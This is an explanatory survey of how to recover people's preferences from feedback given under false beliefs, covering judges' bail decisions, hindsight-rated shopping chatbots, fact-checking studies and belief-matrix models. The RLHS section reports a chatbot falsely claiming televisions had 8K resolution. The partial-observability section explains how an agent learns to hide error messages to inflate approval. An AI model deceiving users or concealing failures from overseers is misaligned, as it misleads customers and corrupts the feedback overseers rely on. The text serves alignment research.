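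These results require exact agreement between the two reward functions, so they don't contradict Hong and colleagues, who allow small errors. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct answer but left the question open. Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the divergence in this case, but it is far too loose to be useful. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, the limit is 80.

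Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They also cite work by Freedman and others showing that wrongly guessing the hidden options a person chose from can be catastrophic.

Hong and colleagues' divergence compares what the real and assumed planners would do given the person's true reward function. An assumed planner can make excellent predictions with the wrong reward function and still be far from the real planner by this measure. Their result therefore doesn't show that better predictions lead to better rewards, which would contradict Christiano. Calculating the divergence requires knowing what the person wants. In the spacecraft game, the researchers knew this because they had set the position of the pad. An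 engineer evaluating a model of an overseer will likewise need some cases where the right verdict is known independently.

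## Factual mistakes that can be checked against the world

Cases with a known right answer are easiest to find when the overseer's mistake concerns a fact. If a reviewer believes that a line of code is harmless, a tester can attack the line on a spare machine, and the result doesn't depend on what the reviewer wants or how they reason. No test of the code could show that the reviewer is wrong to accept a risk for one afternoon, because a preference can't be true or false. Biases are hard to check for a similar reason, since nobody can say that neat code swayed a reviewer too much without first deciding how much neatness should count. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the reviewer as a whole, but a false belief is one part of the planner that an engineer can compare with something outside the reviewer's behaviour.

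### What a check leaves open

Checking a claim shows whether it is true, but the engineer also needs to know whether and how it affected the verdict. Suppose a programmer submits a patch with a comment saying that an earlier function removes dangerous characters from user input. After the reviewer approves the patch, a tester finds that the function doesn't.

The reviewer may not have read the comment, so the engineer can't assume that they believed it. They may have believed it but approved the patch because they trust its author, in which case the comment made no difference. Or the comment may have persuaded them to approve the patch, but if they had learned the truth, they would have remembered that the program runs on a machine with no outside connection and approved the patch anyway.

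A system meant to serve the reviewer mainly needs to know whether knowing the truth would have changed the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer's beliefs are only indirect evidence of that. The reviewer with the isolated machine relied on a false belief, but correcting it would not change the verdict. Another reviewer might never have thought about what users type, and so held no particular belief about it, but would withdraw the approval at once on learning of the hole.

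Testing the code can't reveal what a person would have done, so researchers have looked for evidence in long records of decisions whose outcomes later became known, and in what people choose once they have the facts.

### Judges and missed court dates

A New York judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, and weigh the harm of a missed court date against the harm of jailing somebody who would have returned. Like an approval, the decision combines a belief with a valuation. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asked whether any preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's decisions. If none can, the judge must be predicting badly.

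Let p be the probability that a defendant will fail to appear. Let a be how bad the judge finds a missed court date, and b how bad the judge finds a needless detention. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × a, and detaining them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. The judge should therefore release when

p × a < (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p < b / (a + b).

A judge who minds a missed court date three times as much as a needless detention should release anyone whose risk of missing court is below a cut-off of 25 per cent.

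Outsiders don't know the cut-off or what the judge noticed in the courtroom. But if the judge predicts accurately, everyone they release has a risk at or below the cut-off, and everyone they detain has a risk at or above it. The same is true of the average risk in any group of released or detained defendants, so no released group should miss court more often than any detained group would have if released.

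Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but New York's courts assign judges to cases almost at random within each court and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 per cent of defendants with clean records, and 5 per cent of the whole group are released and then miss court. Even if all of the 10 per cent they detain would have missed court, the rate for the whole group can't exceed 15 per cent. A strict judge releases only 60 per cent of such defendants, and 3 per cent of the group are released and then miss court. That leaves at most 12 per cent of the group who were detained by the strict judge and would have missed court. Since that judge detained 40 per cent of the group, at most 30 per cent (12/40) of those detained would have missed court.

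Suppose the same strict judge also released some defendants with long records, and 40 per cent of them missed court. No single cut-off explains both the releases and the detentions, because the releases require a cut-off of at least 40 per cent and the detentions require one of at most 30 per cent. However the judge weighs the two harms, they would have done better by detaining more people with long records and releasing more with clean ones.

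In a 2022 draft, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each and 243,118 in all. A statistical model, fitted to defendants whom other judges had released, sorted each judge's defendants into ten groups by their risk of missing court. For about half of the judges, some of the released defendants in the riskier groups missed court more often than the detained defendants in the safer groups could have if released. After a correction for testing many judges at once, the share was 24 per cent if a judge's preferences could not depend on who the defendant was. It was also 24 per cent if they could depend on race, 20 per cent if on race and age, and 32 per cent if on race and whether the charge was a felony. So at least five of the 25 judges seem to have made mistakes that preferences of these kinds cannot explain. Allowing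 more varied preferences should only make a judge's decisions easier to explain, so the 32 per cent figure probably reflects how Rambachan formed the risk groups, which differed between versions.

The largest errors all involved defendants in the two safest or the two riskiest groups. The judges acted as if these people differed less than they really did. Suppose two defendants' true risks of missing court are 80 and 20 per cent, but a judge puts them at 67 and 33. The true odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a 16-fold difference, but the judge's estimates imply only a fourfold difference. Estimates of 75 and 43 per cent would also imply a fourfold difference, so the method estimates how strongly a judge's beliefs respond to the facts of a case, but not the beliefs themselves.

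### The assumption behind the test

The test works only if some facts about a defendant affect the judge's prediction but not the judge's preferences. A judge may be harsher towards one race or more lenient with the young, but Rambachan assumes that a history of missed court dates matters only because it makes another missed date more likely.

The test needs this assumption because any apparent mistake could otherwise be explained as a preference. The judge in the example might have a cut-off of 40 per cent for people with long records and 30 per cent for people with clean ones, perhaps out of sympathy for those the courts have already punished often. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact may affect preferences, some set of cut-offs will fit any judge's decisions, as long as the data are consistent with the judge having known something useful that the records omit. The test also can't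 reveal mistakes if nobody can put a limit on what the detained defendants would have done, since the judge might have noticed signs in the courtroom that every one of them was about to flee.

This is a small-scale case of the impossibility result, and Rambachan's assumption about preferences is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Researchers can defend the assumption by citing common practice, or laws and social norms about what judges may consider, or by checking how the results change when they vary it. The appeal to law could fail if a judge ignores the law, because a researcher who had ruled out the judge's forbidden preference in advance would mistake it for a false belief.

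An engineer applying the test to code reviews would need to find facts about a patch that change how risky reviewers think it is but not how much they mind a break-in. The age of a software library might qualify, but the author's name would not, because a reviewer may approve a senior colleague's patch out of trust in their skill, which is a belief, or to stay on good terms, which is a preference. The engineer would also need thousands of reviews per person and enough later break-ins to analyze.

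Rambachan's findings give some reason to correct only the mistakes that a test has identified. He simulated replacing the five or more mistaken judges with a rule based on predicted risk, assuming the worst about defendants whose behaviour nobody had observed. Using the rule only for the safest and riskiest defendants did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20 per cent better, whatever weight he gave to needless detentions. Using it for all defendants did worse than they had at some weights. For defendants of middling risk, the judges' decisions were consistent with accurate predictions, and the judges may have used information that the rule lacked.

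### Preferences revealed by doubtful cases

If a person's predictions are accurate, an observer can run the same reasoning in reverse and work out the person's preferences from their cut-off. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating somebody who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat somebody who is. If q is the probability of a heart attack, the doctor should treat when

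(1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), or equivalently q ≥ c.

If the doctor treats patients whose risk is 11 per cent but not those whose risk is 9 per cent, c is about 0.1, and the doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

Clear cases reveal nothing about this trade-off. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't, so every value of c fits those decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c precisely when the right decision is always obvious. When it isn't, and the doctor always decides optimally, an observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

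ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how many cases fall near the cut-off. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients have risks near the cut-off, the observer needs 738. A reviewer's verdicts on doubtful patches should likewise tell an engineer more about how the reviewer weighs speed against security than verdicts on patches that anyone would accept.

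Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some faults in the doctor's reasoning. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and find the cut-off as before, from about the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, finding the cut-off requires an extra technical condition, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

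But their method requires both the doctor and the observer to know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor has a c of 0.1 but believes that every patient is twice as likely to be having a heart attack as they really are. This doctor starts treating patients at a true risk of 5 per cent. An observer who assumes the doctor's beliefs are accurate will mistake this error for a preference, inferring that c is 0.05 and that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as a needless treatment.

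Rambachan's test wouldn't catch somebody who doubles every risk, because they still rank the patients correctly. It can expose false beliefs about who is at greater risk, but not about how great the risk is for everyone. So a reviewer who thinks break-ins are twice as common as they are may look like one who minds them about twice as much. The simplest way to tell these reviewers apart is to give them the correct figure and see whether they change their verdicts.

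### Shoppers who know what is in the bottle

Sometimes an observer can get similar evidence by comparing people who already know a fact with people who may not. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) did this with headache remedies. Shops sell well-known national brands next to physically identical store brands, which may cost a third as much, according to *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The 2015 paper found that the average consumer chose the national brand 26 per cent of the time and pharmacists only 9 per cent. Chefs spent a smaller share of their money for staples such as salt and sugar on national brands, 12 percentage points less than other people of similar backgrounds.

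The pharmacists show how ordinary shoppers might buy if they were better informed. If the two groups want the same things from a headache remedy, then of the 26 national-brand purchases ordinary shoppers make in every 100, about 17 come from missing or false information, and shoppers would still make the other 9 if they were informed. This is not an experiment, because nobody gave the shoppers any information, and pharmacists may differ in other ways, such as being less impressed by packaging they handle all day. Still, the pattern across products is what one would expect if information mattered. Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink. They concluded that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizable share of the extra money people pay for national brands of health products, but a much smaller share for most food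 and drink, where shoppers can taste a difference or believe they can.

Even if the estimate of 17 is right, it doesn't identify which shoppers are mistaken. In a story carried by WJCT (2013), a reporter asked several people why they had a national brand at home. One man didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, and a woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. Neither reason depends on a false belief about the pills. A lawyer said he had decided finding out wasn't worth his time, so he had no settled belief to correct and a fairly good reason for not having one. A shopping assistant that switched all these people to the store brand because the average buyer is misinformed would misjudge at least two of them.

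### False beliefs that look like dislike

The same confusion between beliefs and preferences arises in studies of discrimination. Suppose an employer pays workers from one region less than workers from another. The employer may dislike people from the first region or believe they do worse work. If both groups work equally well and a researcher assumes the employer knows this, the whole pay gap will look like dislike. Rambachan cites a 2020 paper by Aislinn Bohren and others, *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, alongside a proof that preferences and prior beliefs can't be told apart in choice data when every recorded fact may affect both.

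In this case the researcher may have no equivalent of a record of missed court dates, which affects only beliefs. The researcher can instead ask the employer how good they think each group's work is, or show them the true figures and offer them the same choice again. Suppose the employer first pays $10 to workers from one region and $7 to workers from the other, then narrows the gap to $1 after seeing that both groups perform equally well. A natural reading is that $2 of the original gap came from a false belief and $1 from dislike.

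That reading assumes that the employer believed the figures and did not raise the pay to look fair. If they distrusted the figures, some of the remaining $1 still reflects a false belief. They may also have raised the pay because the figures made it obvious that somebody was watching for discrimination, so some of the $2 could reflect a wish to look fair. An engineer who shows a reviewer a security warning faces the same problems, and can reduce them by asking separately whether the reviewer believes the warning and by keeping the reviewer's second verdict private.

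### Rating advice after learning how it turned out

Developers can also build the correction into training by asking for approval only once the overseer knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot is given the price and features of three products, which the customer doesn't know. Training it on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation rewards it for making products sound better than they are. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the products had it, though none did.

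Liang and colleagues describe the difference as one between two expected values. A customer who rates the advice at once is really rating the outcome they expect, given what they now believe:

immediate verdict = expected value of the outcome, under the customer's beliefs after the conversation.

The chatbot can raise this by changing the customer's beliefs. A verdict given afterwards depends on the outcome itself. Because it would be slow, and sometimes harmful, to let people live with the results of bad advice, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what the customer would do and what would follow:

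hindsight verdict = expected value of the outcome, under the simulator's beliefs.

The simulator doesn't use the conversation to work out what a product is like, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

In the training runs, a language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the verdicts, producing 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. When the chatbot was trained on immediate verdicts, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the customers' choices fell. When it was trained on hindsight verdicts, both rose.

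Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the two trained chatbots before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return it. A purchase that failed the requirement counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

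| | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The second rating is an informed approval, meaning one the overseer gives after seeing the relevant facts. The first column is unusually direct evidence of a factual mistake in an approval signal, because the same people rated the same conversation twice and only their knowledge changed. Their original ratings were more than a point too high by their own later judgement. The ratings before the outcome were almost identical for the two chatbots, so a developer who collected only those would have had no sign that one chatbot was misleading people.

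Participants in the study had an easier judgment to make than real customers do, because the researchers told them what they wanted and one fact about the product settled whether they had got it. Real customers have many wants and discover some of them only after using the product. Learning the outcome can also make people regret a reasonable choice, as when a customer who insures a phone that never breaks marks down advice that was sound when given. The formula for the hindsight verdict deals with this regret by averaging over the simulator's possible outcomes, which works if the training includes enough of them and the simulator's probabilities are about right.

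If the simulator's probabilities are wrong, the chatbot will learn to give advice that suits the simulated world instead of the real one. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot still gains nothing by deceiving the customer, which is an improvement but doesn't remove the error. Outcomes in the shop were easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features. Liang and colleagues say that advice with long and complicated consequences will need simulations that adapt to each situation.

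### Facts that nobody can check yet

Many facts that matter to an approval come out late or not at all. For years, a check against the known facts would have supported Ralph Goers's approval of the Log4j feature. Nobody will ever know what most defendants in New York's jails would have done if a judge had released them.

Checking only some facts can also change which mistakes remain. Suppose a developer corrects every verdict that rests on a false claim about a television's resolution, but cannot check how long the set will last. The chatbot no longer gains approval by exaggerating the resolution, but it can still gain approval by promising that the set will work for ten years. With enough training, its falsehoods would probably shift towards claims that nobody can test in time. The developer would then find fewer and fewer errors among the checked facts, and would be misled if they assumed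 the unchecked facts were just as accurate. It would be safer to treat approval that depends on an untested promise as weak evidence of what the customer wants.

### The checker's own errors

Fact-checkers can be wrong too. Suppose 5 per cent of an overseer's relevant beliefs are false, and an automatic checker flags 90 per cent of the false ones but also 10 per cent of the true ones. Among 1,000 beliefs, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. About two thirds of its corrections would replace a true belief with a false one, even though the checker is right 90 per cent of the time. Excluding verdicts based on flagged beliefs from the training data, as Bernheim and colleagues do with doubtful choices, would at least avoid teaching the system the checker's mistakes.

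A good checker can be hard to build even for questions with definite answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested one on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Their checker used a language model to break down each question and an AI's answer to it into separate factual claims, sorted the claims into supported, unsupported and irrelevant using web searches, and had the model reach a conclusion from the results. The checker was no more accurate than a model that was just asked the question.

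People who check an AI's answers may succeed because they know things the AI doesn't. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. An overseer who does this can correct the system only when they know something it doesn't, which will happen less often as systems learn more.

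### Overseers who cling to a first view

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments that cast doubt on how much an overseer gains from looking up the facts. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with the language model GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its first answer was right on three of the four. People were right about 55 per cent of the time at first and 71 per cent after the conversation, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the model's first answers.

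Participants in that experiment could not check the model's claims independently, so Recchia and colleagues let people search the web in the second experiment. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75 per cent of the time, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI help, and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them test its answer.

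The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. This happened with and without the list, and again in a second round that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their final answers were right 73 per cent of the time with the list and 74 per cent without it. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73 per cent of the time, though ten is too few for a firm comparison.

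Recchia and colleagues think that participants may have become more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims that led to it. For example, a reader who confirms that the three rules cited in a legal argument exist may feel that they have checked the argument, even if it misapplies one of them. This looks like confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. But a non-expert's search may turn up misleading evidence on some of the questions, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Participants moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones, so they weren't just deferring to GPT-4.

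The shoppers changed their ratings sharply because somebody told them one fact, that the television didn't have the resolution they needed. The freelancers had to find the relevant facts and work out what they implied. An informed approval is therefore more trustworthy when the developer can show the overseer the decisive fact than when the overseer has to find it. So false beliefs about a long legal argument or a large patch are much harder to correct than false beliefs about a television.

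Recchia and colleagues found some benefit in showing people the other side. In the first experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before they talked to it. They were more accurate than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Asking overseers to commit to a view before they see the system's answer seems less promising, because the freelancers did this on every question and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

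## Recovering preferences from feedback given under false beliefs

Developers often can't show the overseer the decisive fact before asking for a verdict. They can instead work out what the overseer believed had happened and treat the verdict as a judgment of that, as in the example of the hovering robot hand. The impossibility result still applies, so developers have to learn the overseer's beliefs from something other than the verdicts. Once they know those beliefs, they only have to infer the preferences.

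### A user who sees only the log

Lang and colleagues studied overseers who see only part of what a system does. In one of their examples, an AI agent sets up software on a user's computer and can try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. The user sees only a log of what the commands print. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Suppose the user values the possible events as follows.

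| What happened | What the log shows | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't try to install CUDA | Nothing about CUDA | 0 |
| It tries openly and fails | An error | −5 |
| It tries with errors hidden and fails | Nothing about CUDA | −6 |
| It tries, either way, and succeeds | Success | 6 |

If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent failed secretly or never tried. Lang and colleagues describe the user's beliefs with a matrix. It has a row for everything the user might see, a column for everything that might have happened, and in each cell the probability that the user gives to that event after seeing that log. The verdict on a log is then an average:

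verdict on a log = sum over events of (believed probability × value of the event).

A trusting user might think there is a hidden failure behind only 10 per cent of empty logs. The user would then rate an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

Ordinary RLHF credits each verdict to whatever the agent did. With enough comparisons, it will give a hidden failure a value of −0.6 instead of −6 (apart from a constant added to every value, which changes nothing). If attempts succeed half the time, trying openly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. But by the learned values, hiding errors earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, so the agent learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent makes the user overestimate its work more than the best policy would and scores higher as a result.

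A suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose attempts succeed only one time in ten, so the agent would do best not to try, and the user thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 90 per cent of the time. An empty log now gets −5.4. Trying openly gets 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.9, so the agent tries, even though it usually fails, to avoid the lower score for doing nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a system gives up something of real value to stop the overseer from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

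Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the learned values and the true values favour different policies, the learned policy shows at least one of these two faults, provided that the same events always produce the same log. However, if the user knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their verdicts on any policy would average out to its true value, even with only a partial view of events. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but it shows that the harm comes from the user's wrong beliefs about what the agent tends to do out of view.

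### What the belief matrix recovers

An engineer who knows the belief matrix can look for values that match the verdicts when averaged using the user's own probabilities. The trusting user's −0.6 for an empty log is then what one would expect from someone who hates hidden failures but thinks they are rare, so it is no longer evidence that hidden failures are nearly harmless.

Even so, different sets of values can produce the same averages. Lang and colleagues call the differences that remain the ambiguity. A change to the values belongs to it if some reward function could produce the change and if, for every log,

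sum over events of (believed probability × change in value) = 0.

Suppose that after a successful installation, the user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent had error messages switched off. If success is worth 6 either way, the verdict is 6. If success is worth 15 with errors hidden and 5 without, the verdict is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 6. Under the second set of values, with a hidden failure worth −6, an agent that succeeds half the time averages 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 by hiding errors and 0 by trying openly. Because the verdict fits both sets of values, an engineer who knows the user's beliefs perfectly can still infer the second set and train an agent to hide errors.

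The ambiguity disappears in another of their examples, where the agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long report, which the user dislikes reading. Under ordinary RLHF, a user who takes silence as a sign of success teaches the agent to skip the installation, and a user who doesn't teaches it to print the long report. However, the verdicts and the belief matrix together determine the true values in this example, because the value of a sequence of events must be the sum of the rewards for its stages, and any change to those rewards that altered the values would also alter at least one verdict.

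Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated user, in two settings each. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy all four times. When they included the belief matrix in the fitting, RLHF found the best policy three times. In the fourth case the agent kept hiding errors, as the ambiguity allows. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and they attributed that success to luck.

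Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. If there is ambiguity, modelling the beliefs may give the engineer worse results than ignoring them. In one of their examples, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

A larger obstacle is that nobody could write the matrix down for a real user. A log with thousands of lines is compatible with a vast number of sequences of events, and people don't assign a probability to each one. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features of events they care about.

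### Features, beliefs and weights

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion with the two sums from the robot hand example, one for the true value and one for the verdict. In symbols,

G(x) = sum over features f of λ(x, f) × R(f),

V(o) = sum over features f of ε(o, f) × R(f).

Here x is what the system did, o is what the overseer saw, G(x) is the true value and V(o) is the verdict. A feature f has actual strength λ(x, f) and believed strength ε(o, f), and the overseer gives it weight R(f). The belief matrix is the special case in which the features are the separate steps the system took.

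The same weights appear in both lines, so an engineer who knows what the overseer believed can use the verdicts to find the weights in the second line, then use those weights in the first to calculate what the behaviour was really worth. This assumes that correcting a belief doesn't change the weights. For example, an overseer who learns that some code has a security hole would change their estimate of the code, but not how much they care about security holes.

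### One noticed security hole

Lang and Forré illustrate the method with a reviewer who scores blocks of code. The reviewer cares about exactly four features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the reviewer weights them −4, −2, 1 and 3. The table gives the strength the reviewer believes each feature has in each block, and the resulting score.

| Block | Security hole | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
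|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −6 + 6 = 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 + 3 = −1 |

Block D has a security hole that the reviewer missed. The reviewer gave it 3, but its true strengths match block E's, so it is worth −1.

An engineer who knows the reviewer's beliefs but not the weights can work backwards from the scores. If the reviewer has scored only blocks A to D, the score for D shows that validity has a weight of 3. Subtracting 3 from the scores for A and B gives weights of −2 for syntax errors and 1 for simplicity, which are consistent with the score for C. But any weight for security holes fits the scores, because the reviewer never believed that a hole was present. If the engineer's program assigns security holes a weight of 1, it will value block D at 4 and train the system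 to write more holes.

One noticed hole is enough to fix this. The reviewer's score of −1 for block E means that

(weight for a hole) + 3 = −1,

so the weight is −4. The engineer can then calculate that block D is worth −1. The reviewer approved D, but their other verdicts show that they would have rejected it if they had seen the hole.

The engineer has to know that the reviewer missed the hole in D. If the engineer assumes the reviewer saw it, D implies a weight of 0 for a hole and E implies −4. The least-squares estimate is then −2, half the true size. If the reviewer misses nine such holes for each one they notice, the estimate is −0.4, and a system trained on it will accept a security hole to make the code slightly simpler.

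An engineer can also make the opposite mistake of "correcting" a reviewer who saw the hole in D and accepted it for an afternoon's demonstration. The engineer could handle this case by adding a feature for whether outsiders can reach the program, since the reviewer minds a hole only in programs that outsiders can reach.

The sums also assume that each feature adds the same value regardless of what else is in the code. With these weights, a program with a hole and a validity of 2 is worth −4 + 6 = 2, so enough validity makes up for any hole. The sums therefore can't represent a reviewer who would never accept a hole in a public program. Lang and Forré leave models without this restriction to future work.

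### What the verdicts have to cover

In general, the verdicts leave open any change to the weights that would not have altered a single verdict. For a change d(f) in the weight of each feature, this means that for everything the overseer saw,

sum over features f of ε(o, f) × d(f) = 0.

The effect of the change on the true value of a piece of behaviour is

change in G(x) = sum over features f of λ(x, f) × d(f).

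Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all such effects, leaving out changes to the weights that the engineer already knows are impossible. In their notation it is Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱), where ker(ℰ) contains the changes that alter no verdict, 𝒱 contains the weights the engineer considers possible, and Λ turns weights into true values. With blocks A to D, the weight for a hole can change by any amount, and the true value of D changes by the same amount. Once block E is added, no such change is possible.

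A belief model is called complete if the ambiguity is zero, which can happen even when the verdicts don't determine every weight. For example, if an automatic scanner kept all security holes out of the code, the reviewer's weight for them would stay unknown, but it would never affect the value of anything the system could produce.

A model is certainly complete if the true features of every possible piece of behaviour are a weighted sum of believed features from the things the overseer judged:

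λ(x) = sum over observations o of Z(x, o) × ε(o), for some numbers Z(x, o).

We can use the same numbers to compute true values directly from the verdicts. Suppose the system writes a simple, valid block with two security holes, so that its true strengths are 2, 0, 1 and 1. These are exactly twice the strengths the reviewer saw in block E, plus those in block B, minus twice those in block D. Combining the reviewer's verdicts in the same way gives the new block's true value, 2 × (−1) + 4 − 2 × 3 = −4, though the reviewer has never seen it. Using the weights gives the same answer, −8 + 1 + 3 = −4.

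Lang and Forré point out that, for every bad feature that can occur, the overseer must sometimes believe it is present. This is much weaker than requiring an overseer who never makes mistakes. The overseer may miss most faults as long as they notice some and the engineer knows which ones they notice. However, if no overseer ever recognises a certain kind of fault, the method gives no information about how much they mind it.

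Prior knowledge can replace some of the verdicts. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child scores stories based on their rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories reveal all four weights. Three are enough if the engineer knows that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons equally strongly. Similarly, an engineer who knew that reviewers mind a security hole exactly twice as much as a syntax error could infer the −4 from blocks A to D. But that knowledge is a claim about what people want, and if it is wrong, the inferred weight will be wrong too.

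Some assumptions about an evaluator's preferences are fairly safe. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who watches a robot hand and a button from below and can't tell two mirror-image positions apart. Pressing the button could be worth 1 in one position and −1 in the other without changing any of the evaluator's verdicts. The engineer can rule this out by assuming that the evaluator values mirror-image positions equally.

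Comparisons carry less information than scores. Blocks A, B, D and E all have a validity of 1, so comparing them shows how much the reviewer cares about the other three features but not about validity. Comparisons with block C, which has a validity of 2, also show how much the reviewer cares about validity. More generally, comparisons determine the verdicts only up to an added constant, and Lang and Forré warn that this constant may no longer be harmless when the engineer moves from believed features to true ones.

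### A belief model that assumes the answer

The engineer still has to choose the features, and many choices will fit the same person. Lang and Forré point out that one belief model always fits but is useless. It has a single feature, goodness, with a weight of 1. In block D, the true strength of goodness is −1, but the person believes it is 3. This model reproduces every verdict and every true value, but the engineer can't write it down without already knowing that block D is worth −1, which they were trying to find out.

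A useful belief model must be easier to know than the overseer's values and make those values easy to calculate from their verdicts. Lang and Forré call these requirements philosophical assumptions, because their mathematics applies just as well to goodness as to syntax errors.

Some features, such as harmfulness, mix fact and value. To say how harmful an answer really is, the engineer has to guess some of the overseer's values in advance. If the guess is wrong, the engineer will mistake a disagreement about values for a false belief and correct it.

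This problem is smaller for features that a tester can check, such as whether an outsider can break into the program. The reviewer's answers to questions about these features can supply ε.

### Features that don't match the overseer's

An engineer's list of features will rarely match the overseer's, but Lang and Forré show that it doesn't have to. The engineer's belief model covers the overseer's if, for any weights the overseer might have, some weights in the engineer's model give the same verdicts and the same true values. If the covering model is also complete, any weights that reproduce the verdicts will give the overseer's true values.

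Suppose the reviewer treats all security holes alike, while the engineer's model distinguishes between database holes and leaked passwords. The engineer's model covers the reviewer's, because giving both features a weight of −4 reproduces everything the reviewer does. But if the hole in block E is a database hole, the reviewer's score for it doesn't determine the weight for leaked passwords, so the engineer needs another verdict. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity of a covering model is always at least as large as that of the model it covers.

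A model with too few features can't represent the reviewer's preferences, however many verdicts the engineer collects. If the reviewer gives holes a weight of −4 and syntax errors a weight of −2, a model that counts both as faults has only one weight for the two and can't match the reviewer's. An engineer who is unsure which features matter should therefore use a longer list and collect more verdicts.

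A list of features that is too long can make preferences harder to infer when verdicts are scarce, as in the Log4j case. Suppose Ralph Goers had once rejected a patch because it let strangers run commands on a server. If the engineer's list includes "lets strangers run commands", that rejection shows how much Goers minded, and the engineer can infer that he would have rejected the Log4j feature too if he had known what it did. If the list has a separate feature for each way strangers might run commands, the engineer can't use the earlier rejection to infer his verdict on the Log4j feature.

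### Reading beliefs from a neural network

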